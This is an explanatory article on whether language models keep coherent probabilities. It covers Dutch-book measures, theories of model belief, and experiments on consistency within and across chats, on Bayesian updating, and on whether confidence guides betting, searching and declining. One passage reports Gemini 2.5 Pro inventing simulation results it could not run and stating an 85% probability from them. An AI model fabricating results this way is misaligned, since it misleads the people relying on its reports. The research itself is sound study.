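# Whether language models are under pressure to reconcile contradictory beliefs

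## What a model's beliefs are, and what pressure on them could mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give inconsistent answers. Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that a company's shares will rise tomorrow, and the model answers 60%. In a separate conversation, another user supplies the same information, asks how likely it is that the shares will *not* rise, and gets the answer 50%. The two probabilities add up to 110%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one of these outcomes will happen. It is an open question whether anything in a model, or in the way people build and use it, tends to remove such conflicts. The answer bears on a well-known argument about advanced AI, that agents with incoherent beliefs or preferences do worse by their own standards, so capable agents will tend to become coherent.

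A standard way to measure the conflict is to treat each probability as the price the agent will pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens. The agent pays 0.60 for the bet on a rise and 0.50 for the bet against it, for a total of 1.10. Exactly one of the bets returns 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the market does. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events avoid every Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. In the share example this is 0.05, because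 the guaranteed profit of 0.10 requires two bets of one unit each. It is also how far each answer is from the nearest coherent pair, 55% and 45%.

Nobody trades at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only as a measure of incoherence. They also distinguish coherence from accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is still perfectly coherent. They assess the coherence of a model's responses and leave open whether those responses match anything worth calling its true beliefs.

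### Weights, contexts and conversations

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make one in two stages (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text that is often trillions of words long. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the network predicted. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning that becomes part of their input before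 they answer.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. What varies is the context: the instructions, the earlier turns and the model's own reasoning so far. An instance is a model's weights together with one particular context, a distinction that Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, draw in the same way. Two conversations with one model are two instances. They share every weight and no memory. (Some products copy notes from old conversations into new ones, but those notes are then simply more context.)

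Within a single conversation, one answer can physically affect the next. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the network computes and stores internal vectors for each token it processes, then retrieves the relevant information from them at every later token. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, a single prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to this stored information. No such link connects the instance that answered 60% with the instance that answered 50%. Anything that makes their answers agree must either have shaped the weights beforehand or enter the conversations from outside.

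### What it takes for a model to believe something

Interpretationism, an influential account of belief, ties a system's beliefs to the prediction of its behavior. In the version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which Smolin and Wilder adopt as their starting point, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. Cell biology could in principle explain the purchase, but a desire for coffee and a belief that buying a cup is the best way to get some explain it far more simply, with little loss of accuracy. On this account, a model's belief is a state that an observer attributes to it because doing so predicts its answers and choices across many questions. For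 example, a model would count as believing that a rise is likely if it puts the probability at 60%, accepts bets at those odds and recommends plans that assume a rise is likely. Researchers have begun to test how far real models are predictable in this way.

Because the definition includes the word "rational", a system whose answers conflicted everywhere would have no beliefs at all, and so none that could contradict each other. Beliefs can contradict each other only if enough of the system's other answers fit together. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein see the instability of models' answers across prompts as a challenge to the idea that models have stable belief-like states. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and actual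 use in producing the output.

Smolin and Wilder are more lenient because people show the same faults. People are imprecise when they turn a vague belief into a number, and their answers depend on how they are asked. Smolin and Wilder therefore model a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise. On this view, 60% and 50% could be two noisy readings of one belief, perhaps near 55% for a rise. The incoherence would then be a fault of expression, though anyone who bet on the readings would still lose money.

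In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers sets aside the dispute over genuine belief by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Contradictions between quasi-beliefs raise the same questions about prediction, their disadvantages and their repair, so the choice of word matters little here.

### One believer or two

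A model's beliefs might be held by its weights, the hardware it runs on, or the instance that handles a single conversation. Chalmers comes close to choosing the instance, since he concludes that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. He rejects the weights, in Beckmann and Butlin's summary, because the model is an abstract mathematical function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Goldstein and Lederman also doubt that any one set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does. The hardware is a poor candidate too, since data centres may pass one conversation between several machines and run many conversations on each.

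The remaining candidate is the persona, the character that a model speaks as. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pretraining teaches a model a distribution of personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin hold that a persona must be stable and recognisable across conversations, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They take seriously the possibility that one persona is one mind, active in thousands of conversations at once. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that the matter is far from settled and lists six framings of an AI "self" in current use, including the lineage of successive models and the model together with its surrounding software.

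The kind of fault in the share example depends on which candidate is the believer. If instances are the believers, two forecasters disagree: one puts the chance of a rise at 60%, the other at 50%, and each may be coherent on its own. If the believer is the weights or the Assistant persona, a single believer holds probabilities that add up to 110%.

Even then, the contradiction may be excusable. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell separate instances of the same persona conflicting stories about an event that happened after its training ended. The persona now believes both p and not-p. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. That seems right when the contexts contain different evidence, but it is a much weaker excuse in the share example, where both users gave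 the same information and only the question changed. Results from Smolin and Wilder suggest that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs, but that the reasoning each happens to write makes their beliefs diverge.

For some purposes, it hardly matters what counts as the believer. If a bank lets both instances bet from one account, the account loses 0.10 regardless.

### Norms and pressures

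A coherence norm is a standard that beliefs ought to fit together. A coherence pressure is a process that changes a model or its answers because two of its expressed beliefs or preferences conflict, or because the conflict has bad consequences. Either can exist without the other. A person can be subject to a norm of consistency all their life without anything enforcing it, and a developer could train a system to give consistent answers even if no norm of rationality applied to it.

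*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) addresses the norm most directly. It distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a standard, while a toaster is arational because the standard does not apply to it. To work out whether the standard applies to language models, the paper starts with what makes a state a belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, but imagination has no such requirement. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who imagines it is not.

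The internal states of a model straight out of pretraining exist to help predict text, so a state that does this well is working as it should even if it misrepresents the world. This holds even if the model builds an internal picture of the world, since a false but simple picture might predict the text better. The text is also full of contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and falls under no norm of coherence. On their view, it would be doing nothing wrong if it answered 60% for a claim and 50% for the claim's negation. They expect that on sufficiently incoherent data, its confidence in both could exceed 50%.

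Post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness. Truth then becomes part of those states' function, and they can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so beliefs with this function are also subject to a norm of logical consistency. Perception through a camera, or a training corpus that developers have restricted to true text, might have the same effect.

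To extend the argument to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues first need a way to read a degree of belief off a system that assigns probabilities only to tokens. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" and define

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "sure") and $ds(p)$ the total probability of replies that dissent. Evasive replies drop out. Nothing in the definition forces $cr(p)$ and $cr(\neg p)$ to add up to 1, so a model can fail the norm. The definition covers only the beliefs that a model reveals when asked, and it would mislead for a model that lies.

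The norm rests on a result about accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. A set of probabilities is scored by the sum of its squared distances from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Answering 60% that the shares will rise and 50% that they will not scores 0.41 if they rise and 0.61 if they do not. The coherent pair 55% and 45% scores better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whichever claims turn out to be true. An agent that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent that does not involve bets.

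The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from human feedback to truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they *believe* to be true, and the beliefs of a large pool of raters will contradict each other much as text on the internet does. Models are also trained to two conflicting standards, because developers pretrain them on inconsistent text and then post-train them for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think humans do not face this conflict. When a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or it may have learned its data well, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. To address this, they propose pretraining models on synthetic text with a known amount of inconsistency.

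They also write that coherence norms put "rational pressure" on a model's present state, however that state arose. This pressure is only normative. On their view, a model is at fault if a developer edits one fact in it and leaves related facts unchanged, but their argument doesn't imply that the model will repair itself. They describe such edits as changes from outside rather than as responses to reasons.

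### Where pressure could come from

In the functional sense, a model "feels" pressure to reconcile its beliefs if some process of this kind acts on it, whether or not the model has conscious experience.

Preferences, like beliefs, can conflict. An agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when it could have either. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. No such function fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge that agent a small fee to swap C for B, B for A and then A for C, leaving it with what it started with, minus the fees. This is called a money pump, and it is the counterpart for preferences of a Dutch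 book. The theorems that derive expected-utility maximisation from avoiding such losses need further assumptions.

The most immediate source of pressure is the text already in the model's context. If the same user had asked both questions in one conversation, the first answer of 60% would have been in the context when the model answered the second question, and 40% would have been the natural continuation. This effect lasts only as long as the conversation.

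The training loss acts on the weights, so it can affect the model's behaviour in every conversation. It favours consistency where one consistent picture of the world predicts the text better than a collection of separate patterns would, but where writers disagree, it favours reproducing their disagreement. Later training on new facts raises the question of consistency more directly, because a new fact may contradict what the weights already encode.

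Rewards in post-training can penalise a contradiction only if the grader sees both of the conflicting answers. If a model gives conflicting probabilities of 60% and 50%, neither looks wrong alone. Andrews and Sarkar make a related point about rewards that score one example at a time, and suggest that developers could use the Dutch-book measure to reward whole sets of answers together.

Pressure could come from people exploiting the model, as in Dutch books and money pumps. A trader who finds that the model prices two bets inconsistently can sell it both, over and over. But losing money doesn't change the model's weights. The account's owner bears the loss, which creates pressure on the model only if the owner notices and then retrains it, replaces it or adds a check on its output.

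Lastly, a model might detect a conflict without being prompted and revise one of the answers, most plausibly in reasoning mode, where it can write out both probabilities in one context and compare them. The instance that answered 50% did not have the 60% answer in its context, so it would have had to answer the opposite question itself before it could detect the conflict.

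## Probabilities that conflict across conversations but agree within one

If the answers already in a model's context make later ones more consistent with them, two related questions should produce fewer conflicts in one conversation than in two. Researchers can test this without waiting to see how events turn out, because probability theory fixes how some answers must relate to others. Most of the experiments rely on four rules. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the violations in the table. In the first three rows, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the two answers in separate conversations.

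| Rule | Requirement | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Exclusive options that cover every case have probabilities adding up to 1 | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50%. Someone else wins: 55% |
| Monotonicity | A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one inside it | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60%. At least 75%: 80% |
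| Extensionality | Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3%. A death toll of four figures: 10% |
| Bayesian updating | Evidence moves a belief exactly as far as its strength warrants | Evidence should raise a hypothesis to 97%, and the model puts it at 64% |

Each of the first three violations allows a Dutch book. In the Donbass example, a trader could buy the bet on 70% from the model for 0.60 and sell the model the bet on 75% for 0.80. The first bet pays out whenever the second does, so the trader keeps at least 0.20.

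The fourth rule compares two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, before and after some evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. In the last row, Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight Google model, started from four equally likely hypotheses. A measurement nearly ruled out two of them and favoured one of the remaining two by 29 to 1. The probability of that hypothesis should have risen to 96.7%, but the model, with its reasoning mode off, put it at 64.3%.

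### The same questions in separate chats and in one

Filbry and colleagues used questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, to build ten scenarios for each of the first three rules. A normalisation scenario pairs an event with its negation, an extensionality scenario pairs two wordings of one event, and a monotonicity scenario asks about six thresholds. They gave all 30 scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. They first asked each question in a separate chat, then asked all of a scenario's questions in one chat, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context.

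Across separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of scenarios. Within one chat, the rate fell sharply for all three models and all three rules, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Each combination of model and rule was tested on only ten scenarios, and one violation in 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The fall in violations is too large for the small sample to explain, but the rates themselves are less certain. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small, so a monotonicity scenario fails if any of its 15 pairs of answers is out of order. They also sampled the answers with some randomness and had no baseline for how much an answer varies when a model gets the identical question twice. A few of the question pairs are also not equivalent or exactly opposite. One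 treats Elon Musk's removal as chief executive of Tesla as the opposite of Musk still holding the job in January 2027, but if he resigned, both answers would be no. Another equates courts "blocking" ballot restrictions with courts "striking them down", although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

Coherence was also easy to achieve in the shared chats. Each threshold was harder to reach than the last, so a model only had to avoid raising its probability. For the pairs, it could repeat its previous answer or subtract it from 1.

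Andrews and Sarkar found the same contrast with far more data, though in a narrower domain. They showed GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, 60 days of returns for a share and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events the next day, such as a small rise, a small fall, or either. When they asked about each event in a separate session, a trader betting at the model's probabilities could guarantee a profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. When a single query listed all 14 events, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding alone would produce.

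In smaller groupings, asking about an event together with its complement reduced incoherence, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it. An irrelevant remark in the prompt could also increase it, in the worst cases about tenfold. A shared context therefore seems to help only when it contains something that logically constrains the answer.

A 2023 experiment by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they instructed GPT-4 to begin each answer by writing out the opposite question and then to answer both. The share of event-and-negation pairs whose probabilities summed to more than 0.2 above or below 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Consistency between paraphrases and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve. Conflicts became rarer only between the questions that GPT-4 had answered together.

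Asking related questions in one request does not always make a model's probabilities consistent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, audited Jev, a "typed-decision" model from TypeSafe that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. They asked it ten logically linked questions about each of 160 short passages, which had three possible labels each. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, whether the ten questions were sent separately or together. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but a plausible explanation is that Jev, unlike a chat model, does not use its answer to one question when it answers the next.

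### Whether separate conversations draw on one belief

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the conflicts across chats reflect "the absence of a persistent common representation" and not an inability to apply elementary probability rules. Their results are good evidence that the models can apply the rules, since the same models mostly did so once the relevant numbers were in context. The claim about representation is harder to establish, because a model whose answers are noisy readings of one belief, as Smolin and Wilder suppose, would produce the same results if it adjusted its second answer to fit its first whenever the first was in context.

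When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times in separate sessions, 95% of its answers were the same every time, and averaging the five answers to each question made the model only slightly more coherent. Fluri and colleagues likewise attribute less than 20% of the strong violations they found to randomness. In these experiments, a model's answer to one question was fairly stable across conversations, and the conflict was between its answers to different questions.

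Stable conflicts of this kind can even arise from beliefs that are perfectly coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) showed how in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these are:

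$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The models' answers deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms averaged near zero, and the deviation grew with each extra plus term.

To explain the pattern, Zhu and Griffiths turn to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It assumes a coherent hidden probability $\theta$. A person draws $N$ mental samples from it and blends them with a prior expectation centred on 50%, whose strength is $\beta$. The average answer is then

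$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

Every answer contains the same added constant, $\beta/(N+2\beta)$. The first sum adds two of these constants and subtracts two, so they cancel. In the second sum, one constant remains. The answers therefore conflict even though the hidden probabilities are coherent. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, also fits the pattern.

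A pull toward 50% cannot explain every conflict, however. It raises a probability below 50% by as much as it lowers the probability of the opposite event, so the two would still add up to 1 on average. Jev's answers partly fit this explanation. Li and colleagues found that Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, when coherence requires one third, so the probabilities of its three labels added up to 1.14. It also gave "one of the other two labels" a probability about 0.04 too low. A pull toward 50% would produce roughly these errors. But it would also have lowered Jev's answers to "the label is not X", which were close to the required two thirds.

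Li and colleagues also show that measured incoherence depends on how the probability is obtained. They ran Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off and measured its probabilities both from the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next token and from a number it wrote down. By the first method, the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to a total that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. By the second method, the average gap was 0.122, and the errors leaned toward accepting both. The weights and questions were the same, so at least part of the incoherence came from the method of measurement. Noise does not explain all of the incoherence, because repeated requests to Jev varied so little that noise would account for a gap of only 0.013, about a fifth of the 0.064 observed.

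Mistakes offer another way to look for a shared belief. If a model relies on one picture of the world, a false detail should show up wherever it matters. Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for such repeated errors in GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. The model's mistakes persisted when they rephrased a prompt or switched languages, but the results were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. This suggests that a model may store a stable answer for a family of similar questions without connecting it to other questions that depend on the same fact.

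Agreement within a conversation does not prove that the model has a stable belief either. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of the game 20 Questions in which the model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The paper distinguishes external inconsistency, in which an answer contradicts an earlier one, from implicit inconsistency, in which the model's internal choice drifts to another item while all its answers still fit together. A model that began with a cat could drift to a dog after confirming that the animal has four legs and fur, and nobody reading the conversation would notice. Earlier answers constrain later ones because they are in the text, but the original choice was never written down.

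### Whether stronger models conflict less

Early forecasting tests gave mixed results. Fluri and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with the more capable GPT-4 and counted "strong" violations, those scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs of questions about an event and its negation, the rate was 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also more consistent on paraphrases and on quantities that can only rise or only fall over time. On Bayes' rule, the rates were 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8% for GPT-4. These are not directly comparable with the negation rates, because the Bayes score takes the square root of the error, so any error above 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

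Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules, several of them involving conditional probabilities. They asked each question separately and scored each conflict by the profit a trader could make from it. Their threshold for a failure was a conflict equivalent to giving two mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 110%, as in the earlier share example. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, failed the negation check in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting websites and in 52% on questions built from news articles.

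Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the conflicts with a wrapper around GPT-4o-mini. It sent the model logically related questions, calculated a coherent set of probabilities from the replies, and returned the corrected figure. The wrapper made forecasts more consistent on the rules it enforced, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy. This resembles what happened when GPT-4 wrote out the opposite question, and it is evidence against the idea that repairing one kind of conflict will repair a model's beliefs in general.

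More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. But the models differed very little in accuracy and about a hundredfold in coherence, with guaranteed profits ranging from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, ahead of much newer and stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general capability does not seem to explain these differences in coherence. The comparison is not entirely even, because Andrews and Sarkar left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting. It also covers only share returns, and other tests may rank the models differently. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

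### Updating on evidence

Size does appear to help with Bayesian updating, at least among small models. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models from five families that had been through pretraining only, the largest with about 15 billion weights. One of their examples begins "My favourite author is" and measures the probability that a model assigns to Jane Austen and to William Shakespeare as continuations. The evidence is a sentence placed before it: "I prefer reading social observers." For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they compare

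$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the expected and observed updates should be equal. Imran and colleagues used separate instances to measure the probability before the evidence, the probability after it, and the probability of the evidence itself, so no instance could adjust one to fit another. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 cases.

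The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million weights to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times larger. Across models, it rose closely with the logarithm of size (a correlation of 0.91). Since none of these models had any post-training, pretraining at larger scale must have produced the improvement. But in the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, observed updates grew by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of expected update, and even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The coefficient doesn't measure the size of this shortfall, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. This may be part of why Imran and colleagues found a clear trend while Fluri and colleagues, who measured the size of the errors, found little improvement.

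Filbry and colleagues studied updating inside a single context, where all the evidence is in view. In their version of 20 Questions, the model has to identify an animal. Its beliefs are compared with its own estimates of the answer to each question for each animal, to test whether its conclusions follow from its own premises. Their other task, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins with randomly generated properties. The model receives all the relevant probabilities and the results of up to six experiments, so there is a single right answer that it cannot have memorised.

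With reasoning off, all five models tested drifted far from the reference after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. The stronger models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, as Gemma did in the earlier example.

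All three models that support reasoning did better with it turned on. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their probabilities almost matched the exact ones, and in the earlier example Gemma arrived at 96.7%. In 20 Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of tokens before finishing. Unless stopped, models kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

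The harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so a solver has to estimate the answer by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method but couldn't run it. In the case Filbry and colleagues describe in detail, it made up the results and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When they told it not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins that should have had 16% and 26%, an error that no later evidence could undo. With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a correct simulation, and all four probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the reference.

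Gemini and Gemma gave conflicting probabilities in separate chats even with reasoning turned on. For AI systems that do scientific research, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the system's current beliefs, partly so that those beliefs stay coherent across conversations.

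## Whether one underlying belief explains what a model says and does

A model's belief should affect the probability it states, which bets it accepts, when it looks something up and how easily a user can talk it out of an answer. If one belief explains all of these, contradictions between the model's stated probabilities could be errors in how it expresses that belief, as Smolin and Wilder suppose. If what the model says doesn't match what it does, there may be no single belief to make coherent.

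Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that a model's actions often don't match its confidence. They tested seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence separately from its actions, using three measures of confidence: a number the model writes, the probability it gives to "T" (true) over "F" (false) as its next token, and the share of 100 sampled answers that agree with its default answer.

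### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly. If a market gives a fair coin a 25% chance of landing heads, the profitable bet is on heads. Six of the seven models always chose the profitable side.

The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each prompt gave the market's probability, then told the model to form its own estimate and bet some of its $100 so as to maximise a given utility function. With logarithmic utility, an agent that gives an event probability $p$ when the market gives it a lower probability $m$ should stake this fraction of its money on the event:

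$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

With $p = 0.554$ and $m = 0.454$, the best bet is about $18.30. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the one implied by the forecast the model had made separately, without seeing the market.

Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own forecast favoured, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, betting nothing would have brought most models closer to the bets their forecasts implied. Still, the sides a model took under logarithmic and linear utility correlated at about 0.9, so the bets were not random.

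The market price complicates the comparison because it is itself evidence, and a model seeing it for the first time has good reason to move its forecast toward the price. A partial move wouldn't change which side is profitable. But a model that fully adopted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side, and a fixed habit such as always betting yes could then produce stable bets that conflict with its earlier forecast. Some mismatches may also be trivial, because a small change in the forecast is enough to change the profitable side when the forecast was already close to the price.

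### Searching for answers and standing by them

In another test, Pal and colleagues gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool that would return reliable answers, and told them to use it only when unsure. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, they checked only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it always did, and 0 would mean that confidence made no difference. Most correlations were positive but moderate. They were close to zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B's confidence as measured by token probability.

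Pal and colleagues also tested whether a model stands by its answer when a user says it is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model "belief-consistent" if, on average, it doesn't defer more often on answers it is confident in than on answers it doubts. A stubborn model and a compliant one can both meet this definition, since it doesn't depend on how often they defer overall. The researchers again used a rank correlation, averaged over questions about code, facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

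| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The results depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On the factual questions, Llama's correlation was −0.89 with token probabilities and +0.64 with sampling. By one measure, Llama appears to give up its most confident answers first, and by the other it appears to do nearly the reverse. Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on. They also think it plausible that models have no fixed internal confidence, and suspect that both problems contribute.

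More accurate models tended to be more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the tests. Calibration, or how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen, predicted consistency poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. In the betting test with token probabilities, better-calibrated models were less consistent. These correlations are very imprecise because each covers seven models or fewer, but they give no reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its probabilities.

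### Declining to answer

Confidence has a clearer effect on whether a model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. They then asked the questions again with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and each ten percentage points of earlier confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted its choices far better than question difficulty did, but left most of the variation unexplained.

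Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on new questions. They added or subtracted the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. However, they had sorted questions into the high-confidence and low-confidence groups partly by how likely Gemma was to decline them. The intervention may therefore also have changed its general willingness to answer, which weakens the evidence that confidence caused the difference.

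The confidence that models state in words also predicts this choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in models without a reasoning mode, stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

The confidence level below which a model declines to answer can still be badly wrong for the situation. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that several frontier models almost never declined, even when the penalty was so extreme that the best strategy was to decline often. Kumaran and colleagues explicitly told Gemma to decline whenever its confidence fell below a certain level, but it declined less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. They had to try 20 rewordings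 to find an instruction that it followed reliably.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A model can therefore be more willing to act when it is more confident but still act at the wrong level of confidence. Smolin and Wilder measure these two things separately. For each case, such as one patient who may have kidney disease, they assume that the model has a single degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and that every answer about the case depends on $z$, with some noise.

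When a prompt asks for a probability, the answer follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{stated probability} \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\big)$$

Its average is $z$, and a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. With $z = 0.3$ and $\phi = 20$, for example, the stated probabilities average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

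When prompt $j$ asks for a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model acts is

$$\text{logit} \Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The slope $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The model's decision threshold for a prompt is the value of $z$ at which it is equally likely to act or not, where $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. Suppose the threshold is 20%. With a slope of 4, the model acts about 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.3 and about 4% of the time when $z$ is 0.1. With a slope of 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so the decision depends much less on the belief.

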